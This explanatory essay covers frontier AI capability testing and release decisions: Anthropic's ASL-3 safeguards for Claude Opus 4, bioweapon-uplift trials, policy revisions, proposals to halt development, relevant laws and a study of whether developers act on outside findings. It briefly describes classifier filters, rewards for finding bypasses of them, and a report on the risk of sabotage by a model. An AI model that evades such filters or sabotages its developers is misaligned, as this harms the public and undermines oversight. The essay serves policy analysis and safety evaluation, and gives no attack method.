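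When the choice is between releasing and waiting, each policy implies a view of how bad a needless delay is compared with a miss. A developer that waits only when the probability of danger reaches 95% will release a model at odds of up to 19 to 1 that it is dangerous. By the rule above, that makes sense only if a needless delay is 19 times as bad as a miss. A developer that releases only when the probability is below 5% is treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a needless delay. The first view is very hard to defend for a capability that could contribute to a pandemic.

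In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for models that had reached a capability threshold. In May of that year, Anthropic explained that the policy also required them for models it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" one.

In the system card for its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic divided its tests in the same way. A model that does badly on a rule-out evaluation is judged not to have crossed the threshold. A rule-in evaluation sets a higher bar and is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, which usually requires a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations because rule-in evaluations are much harder to run.

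### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. A model met the ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's own tests focused on biological weapons.

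In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53 and Sonnet 4 by 1.70. Every participant made critical mistakes.

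Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule the capability out. That caution was justified because the groups were so small. Anthropic reported the averages for Opus 4 and the internet group with a spread of ±13 points. If that is the standard deviation among ten participants, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6.

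No model could have reached the upper limit of 5, because the internet group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave the question open, but it couldn't show that a model had the capability.

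The other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task, done as an agent | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score of 22.1% | Above it, as an older model already was |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on at least 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
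| Designing DNA that evades screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | No complete success |
| Four sets of LAB-Bench questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Both scores on the long tasks gave the model credit over five attempts, which suits a rule-out test better than a rule-in test. On a set of creative biology questions, where an attacker couldn't check which answers were right, Anthropic relied on Opus 4's average score of 0.45 rather than its best score over 30 attempts, 0.81.

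Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic applied safeguards to Opus 4 without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model's "clearly superior performance" over Claude Sonnet 3.7 on key tests meant the company could no longer rule out the need for the safeguards. Some outside testers had also found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic was still assessing the model and said it might remove the protections if they turned out to be unnecessary.

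Test results had limited influence on Anthropic's decision to put stronger protections on Opus 4. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put them on its next frontier model, whether or not it had determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and to start improving them through use. A very low score for Opus 4 might have changed the plan, but Anthropic didn't need a high score to go ahead with the protections.

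The main new safeguard was a set of separate AI models that check what users write and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic expected these filters to block some legitimate requests, but only in a narrow range of use. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the filters. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around the filters, and introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

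Soon after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether tests like these measure how far a model could help amateurs develop biological weapons. Anthropic had already acknowledged that written planning trials were substantially weaker proxies for real situations, and that it was unsure how the help it measured would translate into real help. It also kept some thresholds and results secret, which makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

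Anthropic relied on judgement rather than a fixed rule when it decided how to release Sonnet 4. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the long virology tasks, between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds, where Anthropic's scheme called for more evaluation. Anthropic released it with ordinary safeguards, citing, among other things, its modest result in the planning trial and that it remained below the rule-in threshold. Opus 4's 72% on the second task was in the same middle range, but the rest of the evidence favoured treating the two models differently.

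The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from the same summer, found no significant benefit to novices, so the new safeguards may have been unnecessary for Opus 4. But Anthropic didn't have that result in May 2025, and adding safeguards was a less drastic precaution than holding the model back. The criticism of the tests is a good reason to doubt that Opus 4 was dangerous, but a much weaker reason to think Anthropic should have released it without extra safeguards, since poor tests can't rule out a danger either.

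OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a computer to carry out tasks. It treated the system as having "High" biological and chemical capability under its safety policy and switched on the matching safeguards. OpenAI defined "High" as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. The two companies had different policies and tests, but both acted as if a model had a capability they hadn't shown it to have.

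### When a test can no longer change the decision

Even an informative test can't affect a developer's decision to keep its safeguards if the developer would keep them whatever the result. In the earlier example, safeguards were the best option whenever the probability of the capability was between about 0.06% and 8.6%. Suppose a developer starts at 3% and gives the model an easy test that 99% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass. A pass raises the probability to 4.9%, and a failure lowers it to 0.08%. Both are within that range, so the developer should release the model with safeguards in either case.

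Anthropic accordingly shifted its attention to the next level, ASL-4. It released Claude Opus 4.1 later in 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards in place, and the biology results in the *Claude 4.1 System Card* begin with tests for ruling out ASL-4. The tests for ASL-3 follow as "additional" evaluations. Anthropic had already tested Opus 4 for ASL-4, where the concern was substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

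Tests for a threshold can still be useful after the safeguards are in place. They might show that a developer can relax a filter, or help a government decide what to require of other companies. A developer that plans to publish a model's parameters would also need the tests, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters.

### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

By February 2026, Anthropic had found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. In the post announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick, easy tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those passes didn't make a strong case that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available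 by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic could deal with this ambiguity in its own products by adding safeguards. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too weak for that. A company that already takes a risk seriously may need little evidence to add a filter, while a government that thinks the risk is less likely, or worries more about the cost of regulation, needs much more.

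Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to apply a given set of safeguards if a model reached a given capability, and to pause development or delay release if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 (2026) dropped the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Its more demanding proposals for other thresholds, such as security against the most capable attackers, are mostly recommendations.

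Anthropic stopped basing its recommendations on fixed safety levels because, it said, it couldn't specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It recommended that developers instead make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and acknowledged that companies may disagree about what counts as one. It also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it explains how its models' capabilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It sets safety goals in a separate roadmap and grades itself on them, but doesn't treat them as binding.

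Its main argument was that a company that pauses alone may leave the field to less careful competitors. This lowers L in the decision rule. If releasing a dangerous model would cause 10,000 units of harm, but competitors' models would cause 9,000 of them anyway, the release adds only 1,000. But every competitor can reason the same way, and together they may cause harm that none would have accepted alone.

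Another argument for the change, described by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find or declare that a model had reached a high threshold, since declaring it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Weakening the consequences reduces this incentive, but so would letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

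Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, first reacted negatively. They worried that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. On reflection they became more positive, mainly because of the new reports and because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy had an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors went ahead without them. They still criticised Anthropic for largely grading its own work, and added that, by its own reasoning, it should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

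The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, though he accepted that announcing the change openly was better than quietly breaking the old policy later. The post quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be accountable for breaking its promises. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, also quoted in the post, defended the change, saying that the company had misjudged how favourable conditions for policy and coordination would be, and that the new commitments still had some weight.

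Mowshowitz also concluded that a better test doesn't strengthen an if-then commitment if the company can revise the "then" once it becomes inconvenient. Many people had valued outside testers such as METR because a test result could supply the "if". This is a serious point, although Anthropic did introduce the ASL-3 safeguards under the old policy and has kept them. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which is weaker than a promise to do so.

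Anthropic had faced the same ambiguity outside biology. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. As with Opus 4, it took a precaution without first establishing what the model could do, this time by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

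### The next biological threshold

Anthropic now treats its strongest models as having what it calls CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons. The open question is whether any of these models has reached CB-2, which relates to making new weapons of these kinds.

Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold during 2026. In February, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, obtain and use weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic revised this definition in May, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, required that a model be able to substitute for experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle for attackers. The model would have to enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates to do work that otherwise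 requires one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapons need only have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed CB-2, though "this is a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the February wording, that finding would have brought the model much closer to the threshold. Anthropic said it made the revision to track the threat of concern better, and an ability to replace rare experts is more specific than "significant" help. But under the revised wording, a model can now give dangerous people significant help without reaching the threshold.

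Anthropic didn't base its safeguards entirely on whether the model crossed the capability threshold. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5, the general-use version of the same model, with almost all biology questions blocked because it worried that skilled attackers could disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. This was a broad precaution for a model below the threshold, and it placed a heavy burden on legitimate biologists.

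The tests are becoming a limitation. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic relied heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Human studies may be the best available evidence on whether a model can replace experts, but they are slow, and few people have the relevant expertise.

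Anthropic's other results in 2026 follow the same pattern. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

That doubt concerns the next model more than this one. A test can correctly show that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold without showing that its successor will be far above it. To guard against this, Anthropic's early policy included a safety buffer meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale between tests. But in October 2024 the company admitted that it couldn't use its techniques to make confident predictions about the buffer. Developers can protect against a jump they can't forecast by preparing the next level of safeguards before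 they train the model, as Anthropic did before Opus 4.

### Halting when the assumptions are unjustified

A stricter response is to stop development until developers can defend their tests. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt work on high-risk systems if a test reveals unacceptable danger, or if outside experts aren't convinced that the developer's assumptions hold "with very high probability". Developers would publish their reasoning unless it might alert attackers to new threats.

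One of the proposal's two claims is that nobody should use a test as evidence of safety if its assumptions are unjustified. The decision rule supports this claim whatever the prior odds. If nobody knows the test's detection rate, a negative result might have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the decision then has to rest on what people believed before the test.

The other claim is that development should stop in that situation. This follows only if the prior odds multiplied by L exceed 1. For example, if 1 model in 1,000 is dangerous, a general halt stops 999 harmless models for each dangerous one, so it is worthwhile only if L exceeds 999. Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with catastrophic harm, for which L could well be that high. People who reject the proposal may think dangerous models are less likely, use a lower L, or both, and arguing about the quality of the tests will not settle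 that disagreement.

The length of the halt also matters. Suppose a dangerous release would do 10,000 times as much harm as a month's delay. A ten-month delay reduces that ratio to 1,000, about the break-even point in the same example. A halt could easily last longer, because Barnett and Thiergart think many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, especially for systems that might cause harm on their own. Applied strictly today, their proposal could stop the most advanced development indefinitely. Some people would welcome that, but it would also delay useful medical and scientific work, and safety research that depends on strong models.

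If only some developers have to stop, they also lose ground to the others, which is a reason to apply the rule to everyone. Anthropic concedes in its own policy that its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers had to make safety arguments and whether those arguments were good enough. A less drastic rule would prevent developers from relaxing any safeguard based on a test they can't defend. It would preserve most of the incentive to improve the tests, but it wouldn't protect against a model that is dangerous even with its safeguards.

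### What the law requires

European and Californian law require much less than this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice gives the details, and Williams and Freund note that the "Safety and Security Reports" developers produce under it contain roughly the same information as Anthropic's Risk Reports.

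California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach in its title. Companies design their own methods for managing catastrophic risk and disclose the supporting evidence, and government bodies can check their claims. According to Williams and Freund, the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

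The Carnegie report presents SB 53 as an answer to the "evidence dilemma" described earlier, because the law is meant to produce evidence for later decisions. It can do this without an official finding that any model is dangerous. But neither law sets a test score at which a developer must stop, and both leave developers considerable freedom to choose their own thresholds. California also still has to decide, among other things, how detailed companies' safety frameworks must be.

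### Whether companies act on outside results

An outside test can affect a deployment decision only if the developer responds to it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that developers do respond. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. It classified 211 of the findings as possible safety hazards under developers' own safety policies, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk.

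The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a model change, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure means that the public usually can't tell whether companies acted on the findings, not that companies ignored them all. A developer may fix a problem without announcing it, especially if describing the flaw would help attackers, or may credit its own staff for a change that an outside report prompted. This lack of public information is a weakness in a system where companies choose the tests, set the thresholds and decide what to do about the results.

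The researchers compared AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal arrangements for access, response, repair and follow-up. Requiring companies to reply to each serious finding within a fixed time would be a modest start. A company could still disagree with a finding, but it would have to explain whether it doubted the test, thought the capability unlikely or considered the harm small enough to accept.
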